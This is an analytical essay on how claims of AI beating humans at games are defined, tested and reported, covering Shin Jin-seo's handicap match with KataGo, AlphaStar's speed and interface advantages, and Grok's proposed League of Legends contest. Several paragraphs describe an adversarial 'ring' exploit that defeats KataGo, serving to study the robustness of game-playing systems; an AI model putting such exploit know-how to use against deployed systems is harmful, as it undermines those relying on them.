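In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul. He had called winning an even game "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*, so he received a two-stone handicap in each game, worth roughly 18 points. Forecasts shown on the broadcast gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start, but he lost the first game. He won the next two by 4.5 and 11.5 points.

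The other terms also favoured Shin. The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, followed by 30-second periods, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo could consider 26,000 variations in those 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. If a variation is about the same as a visit, that is still a superhuman amount of search.

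Shin prepared for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with a two-stone handicap. In the second game, he played a standard opening sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board and left KataGo less room for complications. This is a sound strategy for protecting a lead and is unrelated to rings.

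Three games are weak evidence, whether a human or a machine wins them. Shin's 2–1 win is compatible with only a 14% chance of winning each game, and he said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. Shin, the best player in the world, needed that two-stone head start to win by good ordinary play, while Pelrine, an amateur who knew about the ring, could give a similar program nine stones and still win. Pelrine's opponent predated most of the repairs, so KataGo in 2026 would presumably be harder to beat that way.

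### What the ring shows about generality

The ring shows that even within one game, a machine can beat every professional yet fail to understand something a club player does. Novices can learn to defend against it from a short explanation, but KataGo still lost to variants after training on thousands of examples. Its skill depends more than people had realised on whether positions resemble those in its training.

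KataGo's wins over people still reflect real strength, because its decisions are better than a professional's in the positions that ordinary games produce. The test was also harsher than any that people face, since no champion has had to play someone who practised for months against an exact, unchanging copy of them. Such an opponent might well find strange weaknesses in a person too. Tseng and colleagues partly meet this objection by asking whether the program makes game-losing blunders that a person would not, and it does. A person who lost to the ring would also be wary of it in the next game, but KataGo's network stays the same until someone retrains it.

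The ring attack on KataGo does not show that other kinds of AI have comparable faults, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But they chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit, so its failure is a reason to check other systems before trusting their records of wins.

### Why a rematch is a weak test

A rematch adds a few games under much the same conditions, often against a different version of the program. Kasparov played 12 games over two matches, against a different machine in each. Open play gives the same people time to try ideas, fail and try again. That is how the Quake III testers learned to beat DeepMind's agents on a fixed map, and probably how one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row.

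But open play reveals only the faults that someone looks for. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before their attack. Most users wanted to learn good moves from it and had no reason to spend hundreds of games trying moves that looked terrible. A better test would keep the program fixed, let anyone play it as often as they like, and reward people for beating it by any legal means, including with their own programs.

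Changing the board or the rules in a way that training did not cover tests whether a program's skill carries over to new conditions. Neither a rematch nor a long series can test this. KataGo trains on boards from 7×7 to 19×19, so good play on a small board is little evidence that it can adapt. A small-board test would also have missed its weakness to the ring attack, which won only on boards of 12×12 or larger. Canaan and colleagues mention a more demanding change, asking the champion to lose on purpose. A good human player could do that at once, but a program trained only to win would probably need new training or new code.

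## How milestone claims are defined, checked and reported

People who agree on every fact about a contest can still disagree about whether the machine reached a milestone, because they define the milestone differently. For example, people wrote several definitions of success at StarCraft II, at least one of them before AlphaStar had played a professional.

That early definition comes from AI Impacts' 2016 survey of AI experts, which asked about a program that receives only a video of the screen and wins at least half its games against the best players. The median answer was a 50% chance that such a program would exist by 2021, Korzekwa reports. AlphaStar did not meet the definition, because it always received lists of units and their properties instead of a picture. It's also doubtful that it won often enough. Its ten wins came against two professionals who were not the best in the world,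 and its later ladder rating implied that, playing its strongest race, it had a 46% chance of beating one of them, TLO.

As Korzekwa describes it, the item restricts what the program sees but not how fast it acts. A program that read the picture and fought at 1,500 actions per minute (APM) would have qualified, and StarCraft players would presumably have complained about it as they did about AlphaStar.

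Korzekwa addressed this gap with his own informal survey in early 2019. He asked when people expected to see a program that plays using only the picture on the screen, acts and reacts no faster than a person, and is still "very clearly better than the best humans". He intended this standard to convince almost anyone that machines had beaten people at the game for reasons other than speed. The median answer was two years, which again pointed to 2021.

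AI Impacts later used a much easier standard for a different purpose. In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) estimated how long AI took to go from beginner level to strong professional level, and counted AlphaStar's win over MaNa as the end of that period.

| Definition | What the program may see | Speed | Result needed | Did AlphaStar meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
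| AI Impacts' timeline, 2020 | Anything the rules don't hide | No limit | Beat a strong professional | Yes, in December 2018 |
| Expert survey, 2016 | Video of the screen | No limit | Win at least half its games against the best players | No |
| Korzekwa's question, 2019 | Screen pixels | Human level | Be very clearly better than the best players | No |

No publicly known program had met either of the stricter definitions by the end of 2021. AI Impacts kept the screen-video item in its 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it evidently didn't think AlphaStar had settled the matter, though it may also have wanted answers it could compare with the earlier ones. The missed date is only weak evidence that the task is hard, because the forecast partly depends on whether anyone tries, and a laboratory that has already made headlines with StarCraft has less reason to spend money on a version that plays from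 screen images.

A claim that a system wins "at least half" of its games is also hard to verify. Establishing even a modest lead takes well over a hundred games, and no show match has been close to that long. A public ladder can provide enough games, but few will be against the best players.

### Dating the human range

Korzekwa's timeline begins in 1998, when the original StarCraft came out. He did not count the game's built-in opponent because it could see what the other player was doing, which a person can't. From private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs for tournaments, he got the impression that it had been possible from the start to write a program without this advantage that could beat a beginner. AlphaStar beat MaNa about 21 years after the game's release.

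Korzekwa was careful not to overstate AlphaStar's level at the end of this period. He wrote that beating MaNa, who had apparently finished 13th in the 2018 championship standings, did not make AlphaStar the stronger player in general, only a player at "a broadly high professional level". He also warned that AlphaStar would compare less favourably if it could not give commands faster than a person. Yet in his summary of the dates, he labels the same period "beginner to superhuman". Anyone who quoted only that label would report a much stronger claim than the one he argued for.

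The 21-year figure also treats two games as one. The beginner's level refers to the original StarCraft, while AlphaStar played StarCraft II, which came out in 2010. Measured from StarCraft II's release, the crossing would have taken about eight years, assuming simple programs could also beat beginners at that game from the outset. Measured from the original game until a program meets the 2016 survey's definition, it would have lasted at least 28 years so far.

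The spread from 21 to 28 years matters little to someone asking whether machines pass through the human range in months or in decades. But a timeline that ends before the last step, from beating one strong professional to beating the best on human terms, doesn't help a forecaster estimate how long that step takes.

### What viewers thought had decided the matches

In the same informal survey, Korzekwa asked people why AlphaStar had won. He sent it to his Facebook friends, his colleagues and a Facebook group for effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. Of the 22 people who replied, two failed an attention check, leaving 20 usable answers. Respondents rated their own expertise at an average of 4.6 out of ten for StarCraft II and 4.9 for AI.

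Respondents scored 12 possible factors from 1 to 5 for their importance in the matches against MaNa. They rated peak APM and camera control highest, and the choice of map and professional lowest. Weighting the answers by expertise made almost no difference. All the respondents thought AlphaStar's control of its units in battle had been important. DeepMind had pointed to AlphaStar's modest average APM, but these viewers apparently thought the average was the wrong measure.

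The survey is evidence of what people noticed, not of what caused the wins. The map scored low, for example, although AlphaStar had trained and played all its matches on a single map and an unfamiliar one could well have hurt its play badly. Viewers never saw that happen and had no particular reason to think about it. The sample was also small and far from random, and five respondents had some connection to AI Impacts.

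Some respondents did not rate AlphaStar as at least equal to the best humans, even though it had won ten of its eleven games against professionals, so they can't have been defining that level by the score alone. Surprise alone doesn't explain their ratings either, since eight had expected this level of play at around this time, seven had expected it later, one had expected it earlier, and four had no expectation.

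Korzekwa asked people to rate AlphaStar's "macro", which players contrast with micro, the control of individual units. He discarded the answers after finding that people use "macro" in at least three senses. He also decided that he had not worded his forecasting questions carefully enough to infer much from the replies.

### Grok's challenge to League of Legends players

In November 2025, Elon Musk announced the conditions for a future contest to see whether Grok 5, the next language model from his company xAI, could beat the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is a game for two teams of five, much like Dota 2. According to PCGamesN's *Elon Musk wants Grok AI to challenge League of Legends' best esports team*, Grok would view the monitor through a camera, with the equivalent of 20/20 vision, and its reaction speed and click rate would be limited.

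Setting the conditions first prevents anyone from choosing a flattering measure of speed after seeing the result, and lets people who think the terms are too generous say so in advance. These terms are also stricter than those of most earlier contests, since AlphaStar and OpenAI Five never had to interpret images. But they cover only part of the difference between Grok and a human team.

| Advantage | Under Musk's conditions |
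|---|---|
| Game facts delivered as data | Removed |
| View of the whole map at once | Removed, if Grok has to move the game's view as a person does |
| Faster reactions | Removed or reduced, depending on what counts as human |
| More clicks | Removed on average; bursts depend on how the cap works |
| More accurate clicks | Not mentioned |
| Equally sharp sight across the whole screen | Probably left |
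| Five players controlled by one model | Left, unless separate copies have to communicate as people do |
| More practice | Left |
| No tiredness or nerves | Left |

The eyesight rule probably gives Grok a larger advantage than it seems to. A person with 20/20 vision sees that sharply only at the centre of their gaze. Canaan and colleagues point out that the human retina has blind spots and poor resolution at the edges, limits a program may not share. A camera with 20/20 sharpness everywhere would let Grok read the small overview map in the corner while following a fight in the middle of the screen, whereas a person has to look from one to the other.

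The caps should be stated as numbers. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* describes the limit as the speed of a professional player, while TweakTown's *Elon Musk challenges the best League of Legends team to vs Grok* describes it as the speed of a human, which may be quite different. The Quake III matches showed that people respond far more slowly in a real game than in a simple reaction test, so a machine that reacted to every event at test speed would stay within a "human" limit and still be much faster than human players. A cap on click rate also needs a stated time period, since an average over a whole game would allow bursts like AlphaStar's. AlphaStar's later limit, which applied to any five seconds, is a better model because anyone with the replay could check it.

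The caps might never matter, because large language models have mostly been too slow for live games. The conditions could also put Grok at a disadvantage, since human players hear the game as well as see it, and Musk mentioned only a camera.

TweakTown supposed that five cameras would watch five computers and feed a single model. If so, Grok's players would never have to tell each other anything, while the human team would have to talk throughout. OpenAI Five got the same advantage from its five identical networks. One more sentence in the rules could remove most of this advantage by limiting each copy of Grok to seeing one screen and communicating only by voice or the game's own signals.

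The practice matters more for Musk's larger claim that Grok 5 was "designed to be able to play any game just by reading the instructions" and experimenting. But PC Gamer's *A Grok update was apparently delayed*, citing an investigation by Business Insider, reports that xAI had a "war room" dedicated to teaching Grok League of Legends. A win after months of special training would show that Grok could become very good at that game, but would be little evidence about other games. To test Musk's claim, someone outside xAI would have to choose the game after the company had finished the model, and give Grok only the instructions and some time to experiment.

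### A match that has not happened

Musk's post mentioned only the best human team and did not name an opponent, according to PCGamesN. Fans alerted T1, the South Korean team that had won the last three world championships, and T1 replied that it was ready. The co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, answered "let's discuss". The offer became firmer in later reports. IBTimes Australia wrote that Musk had specifically named T1 and that the match was "scheduled for 2026", though the same article said nobody had confirmed a date. *Faker expresses confidence in proposed LoL match with Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) is more cautious, and reports that T1's captain, Lee Sang-hyeok, known as Faker, believed his team could win.

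The difference between T1 and "the best human team" became important a year later. T1 lost its 2026 world championship semi-final 3–1 to the Chinese team Bilibili Gaming, as Championat's *«Я вернусь сильнее»* (2026) reports. After that, a win over T1 would be a win over excellent players who were no longer the reigning champions, so it would not clearly meet the target Musk had set.

The match doesn't appear to have taken place by December 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *A Historic Showdown Since "Lee Sedol vs AlphaGo"* had reported that xAI planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. On 10 November, Musk was still describing Grok 5 as a future model and expected it to overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within "2 or 3 months", according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

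The delay in Grok's match shows that a public challenge is a weak commitment when the developer can decide whether and when to play. It doesn't show that Grok would have lost, and an unplayed match isn't a win for people. If companies play only when their systems are ready, the public record will contain more machine wins than a fixed schedule would have produced.

AlphaStar may be another case of selective reporting. On 3 November 2018, at Blizzard's convention, someone asked whether people could play against the program that day, and Oriol Vinyals of DeepMind answered that it was "a bit early in the research". DeepMind held secret matches against TLO and MaNa in December and announced them in January, when it already knew it had won all ten. DeepMind was entitled to test its program in private, but it would have had no obligation to disclose a loss, and viewers in January could not know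 how many such trials there had been. Announcing the date of a match beforehand and promising to publish the result would solve this problem with almost no effort.

### What a report needs to include

Vanessa Volz and Boris Naujoks argued in *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (2020) that researchers had no standard way to report how a program plays a game. They proposed guidelines intended to give readers enough information to compare AI methods without bias. They focused mainly on comparing programs with each other, but missing information has caused at least as much confusion in matches between programs and people.

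Published milestone claims are often true but don't cover what readers want to know. DeepMind said that AlphaStar beat MaNa "under professional match conditions" and "without any game restrictions". Those phrases describe the game, which used a competitive map and the normal rules, unlike OpenAI Five's matches, which were limited to a short list of heroes. They do not cover the interface, though a reader could easily think they did. Similarly, a report of a score of 35 at the mathematics olympiad should include the number of attempts, and a report of an ARC-AGI-3 score should name the harness.

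Sometimes the press, rather than the developers, exaggerates what a program has achieved. Canaan and colleagues compared what the makers of well-known programs wrote with how newspapers reported it. Deep Blue's designers avoided speculating about the future of AI in their paper on the machine. The Weekly Standard, in an article titled "Be Afraid", dismissed Deep Blue's play in the first game as calculation and "not artificial intelligence", then credited it with brilliance and humanity for winning the second. Deep Blue was the same kind of program in both games, and the writer was judging how its moves looked. Kasparov resigned the second game, the one that looked most human, in a position he could have drawn. Another article, about AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, claimed that AlphaGo had become self-aware and built an AI as smart as itself.

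Writing about OpenAI Five, Mike Cook warned that very good play in a few parts of a game, such as large team fights, can make viewers think a program is equally good at the rest. Canaan and colleagues also discuss this warning. Cook's examples of possible gaps included unusual combinations of heroes and "creep pulling", which means luring computer-controlled units off their path. Researchers can guard against this impression by reporting which situations the program handled badly or never encountered.

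People can also test a program's judgement by copying its choices, which doesn't depend on the program winning a match. On the opening backgammon rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1, most experts used to leave a single piece exposed on a valuable point, hoping to secure the point next turn. IBM's program TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost pieces. Computer analysis, which plays a position out many times and compares the results, later confirmed that splitting was better, and it is now the standard move for those rolls.

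If a machine's opening move still works when a person plays it, that is good evidence of the machine's skill, because speed cannot make an opening move better. AlphaStar's massed Stalkers might fail this test if they win only for a player who can control units as AlphaStar does. Failing the test does not prove a lack of skill, since a machine may find a sound strategy that is too hard for people to carry out. But when people play better by adopting a machine's ideas, the machine's interface is not a plausible explanation for why those ideas work.

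### Who stands for the humans

A claim of superhuman performance also depends on the people in the comparison. In *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations* (2025), Kevin Wei and colleagues present a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting human baselines, which are measurements of how well people perform the same task. They applied it to 115 published baselines for language models and similar systems and concluded that existing methods are not rigorous or well documented enough to measure the difference between people and machines reliably.

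The choice of comparison group alone can change whether a machine counts as better than humans. On Final Jeopardy, which doesn't involve the buzzer, average contestants were right 50% of the time, the 100 best players 60%, and the top ten 66%. A machine that answered 55% correctly would do better than average contestants but worse than the other two groups, so a claim of "human level" means little unless the report says which group it used.

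Leaving out people who fail raises the human baseline. ARC Prize uses the median number of actions among people who finished a level. Suppose ten people try a level and four finish it. A machine that takes the median number of actions has done better than about eight of the ten: the six who didn't finish and two of the four who did. Yet its score only matches the human baseline. Leaving out those who fail is reasonable for comparing machines with people who can do the task, but reports should give the number who failed next to the score.

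Small comparison groups add uncertainty that is easy to leave out of a report. If five professionals average 80 points on a test and their scores have a standard deviation of 10, the usual 95% interval for the average professional runs from about 68 to 92. A machine that scores 88 has beaten the group's average, but the data don't show that it is better than the average professional. With 100 professionals and the same average and spread, the interval would shrink to roughly 78 to 82, and a score of 88 would be convincing evidence that the machine is better.

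Reports should also describe how both sides prepared and how much effort the people made. People who have never seen a test are a poor comparison for a model given worked examples. A model given no examples is an equally poor comparison for people who have had them, as Lampinen found with nested sentences. Hackenburg and colleagues handled this unusually well in their persuasion experiment by giving the human persuaders coaching and the chance to win prize money, so the AI's lead cannot be explained by lazy or unprepared opponents.

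### Whether the advantages should count

Much of the dispute about AlphaStar was between people asking different questions. Korzekwa wanted to know whether it made better decisions than people. He argued that everyone already knows that when computers can do something, they can do it faster than we can, so a win through speed or through keeping track of more at once doesn't teach us much. It makes sense to limit the machine's advantages for this question, because they make it harder to answer.

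Matching human limits exactly is difficult. Korzekwa had a complete list of the commands in each game and still could not cleanly separate careful orders in battle from routine production and meaningless clicks. He thought a few months' work and better software would bring him closer to an answer but would not remove the uncertainty about what counts as human performance.

Setting a machine's speed limit below human level avoids most of the work of measuring how fast people are. Korzekwa thought it reasonable to limit AlphaStar to 215 actions per minute, or about 18 in five seconds. This was the lowest combat peak he had found for a winning professional, so a person can win at that rate. Some StarCraft players say they will be impressed only when a program wins with fewer actions than a person. If one did, nobody would need to know exactly how fast people are, because any error in measuring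 them would disadvantage the machine.

A cap on the number of actions is probably workable. AlphaStar hardly became weaker when DeepMind halved the number of commands it could give, although its opponents in that test were other versions of itself. But such a cap doesn't limit how precise each action is. A long delay would also make precision less useful, since the target may have moved by the time a command takes effect. But too much delay defeats the purpose. McDonald and colleagues found that it made play in Footsies almost random. A loss under severe limits is also hard to interpret, because the machine may have chosen well but been unable to carry out its choices.

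Canaan and colleagues think that beating people in a fair game could never prove that a machine has human-level intelligence. They call a contest unfair if one side gains a substantial advantage from circumstances that should not affect the game. But people disagree about which circumstances those are, even within one game. For example, some online games let players pay for an advantage, and their communities argue about whether this is acceptable. Machines differ from people in all seven dimensions that Canaan and colleagues list, and each difference is a matter of degree. Removing all these differences would mean giving the machine a human body, human emotions and something like a human childhood, which would make it more or less a person.

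Canaan and colleagues are right that one game can't establish human-level intelligence. Their argument weakens narrower claims much less, because a comparison can be useful without being completely fair. A long match between two human chess players shows which is better at chess, even though their educations, memories and nerves differ. A match can test judgement as long as the other differences between the players favour the loser or are too small to explain the result. Canaan and colleagues don't dismiss game milestones. They observe that after one is reached, researchers usually try to make the system depend less on human expertise, huge amounts of practice or very fast reactions, which Canaan and colleagues count as progress.

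Korzekwa responded to the difficulty of comparing AI with people by paying less attention to exact comparisons and more to the broad course of events. Comparing AlphaStar with people was hard even though StarCraft II records everything a player sees and does. Comparisons will be harder in driving, which has no simple winner, and in novel writing, where nobody has a clear measure of quality. He concluded from AlphaStar that either AI can plan ahead, balance priorities and develop tactics that work, or a game that seemed to require those abilities does not require them, at least not at a high level. This conclusion holds whoever is right about AlphaStar's speed.

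Watching the trend suits someone who wants to know how quickly AI in general is advancing, but it can't show whether AlphaStar won because it could plan or because StarCraft rewards speed more than people realised. If AlphaStar really could plan, similar methods might work in many other places, whereas we would learn more about StarCraft than about AI from a win that depended on speed. Only the kind of detailed comparison that Korzekwa found so frustrating can distinguish these explanations. Watching the trend also leaves room for arguments over definitions, as the different possible lengths of the StarCraft crossing show.

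In a 2019 essay on AlphaStar, summarised by Canaan and colleagues, Haomiao Huang saw no reason to regret that the program won through its control of units. Huang argued that DeepMind was using StarCraft to develop methods for solving complex real-world problems, where a system that discovers what it is unusually good at and builds a strategy around it is doing what its makers should want. Canaan and colleagues accept much of this argument, noting that taking many actions a minute, or using more information than a person could process, may be unfair in a game but extremely desirable in real work.

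Huang's argument is the strongest of these for judging what a system could do for its user or to its target. A fast program attacking someone's computer is no less dangerous because its speed gives it an unfair advantage. But the argument applies only where the work has the same interface as the game. Software that trades on an exchange or defends a network receives information as data and sends decisions as commands, so a speed advantage should carry over almost in full. A robot has to recognise objects and move real limbs, so a program that won a game using exact coordinates may lose most of its lead when controlling one. Canaan and colleagues also point out that a superhuman system is not a practical replacement for a person if running it costs several times the person's wage.

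Speed can also hide a weakness that matters in use. AlphaStar's control of its Stalkers was useful, but MaNa still won their sixth game with repeated raids. Someone buying such a system for fast, repetitive work would want to see its results at full speed and also know how it behaves when an opponent repeatedly exploits a weakness.
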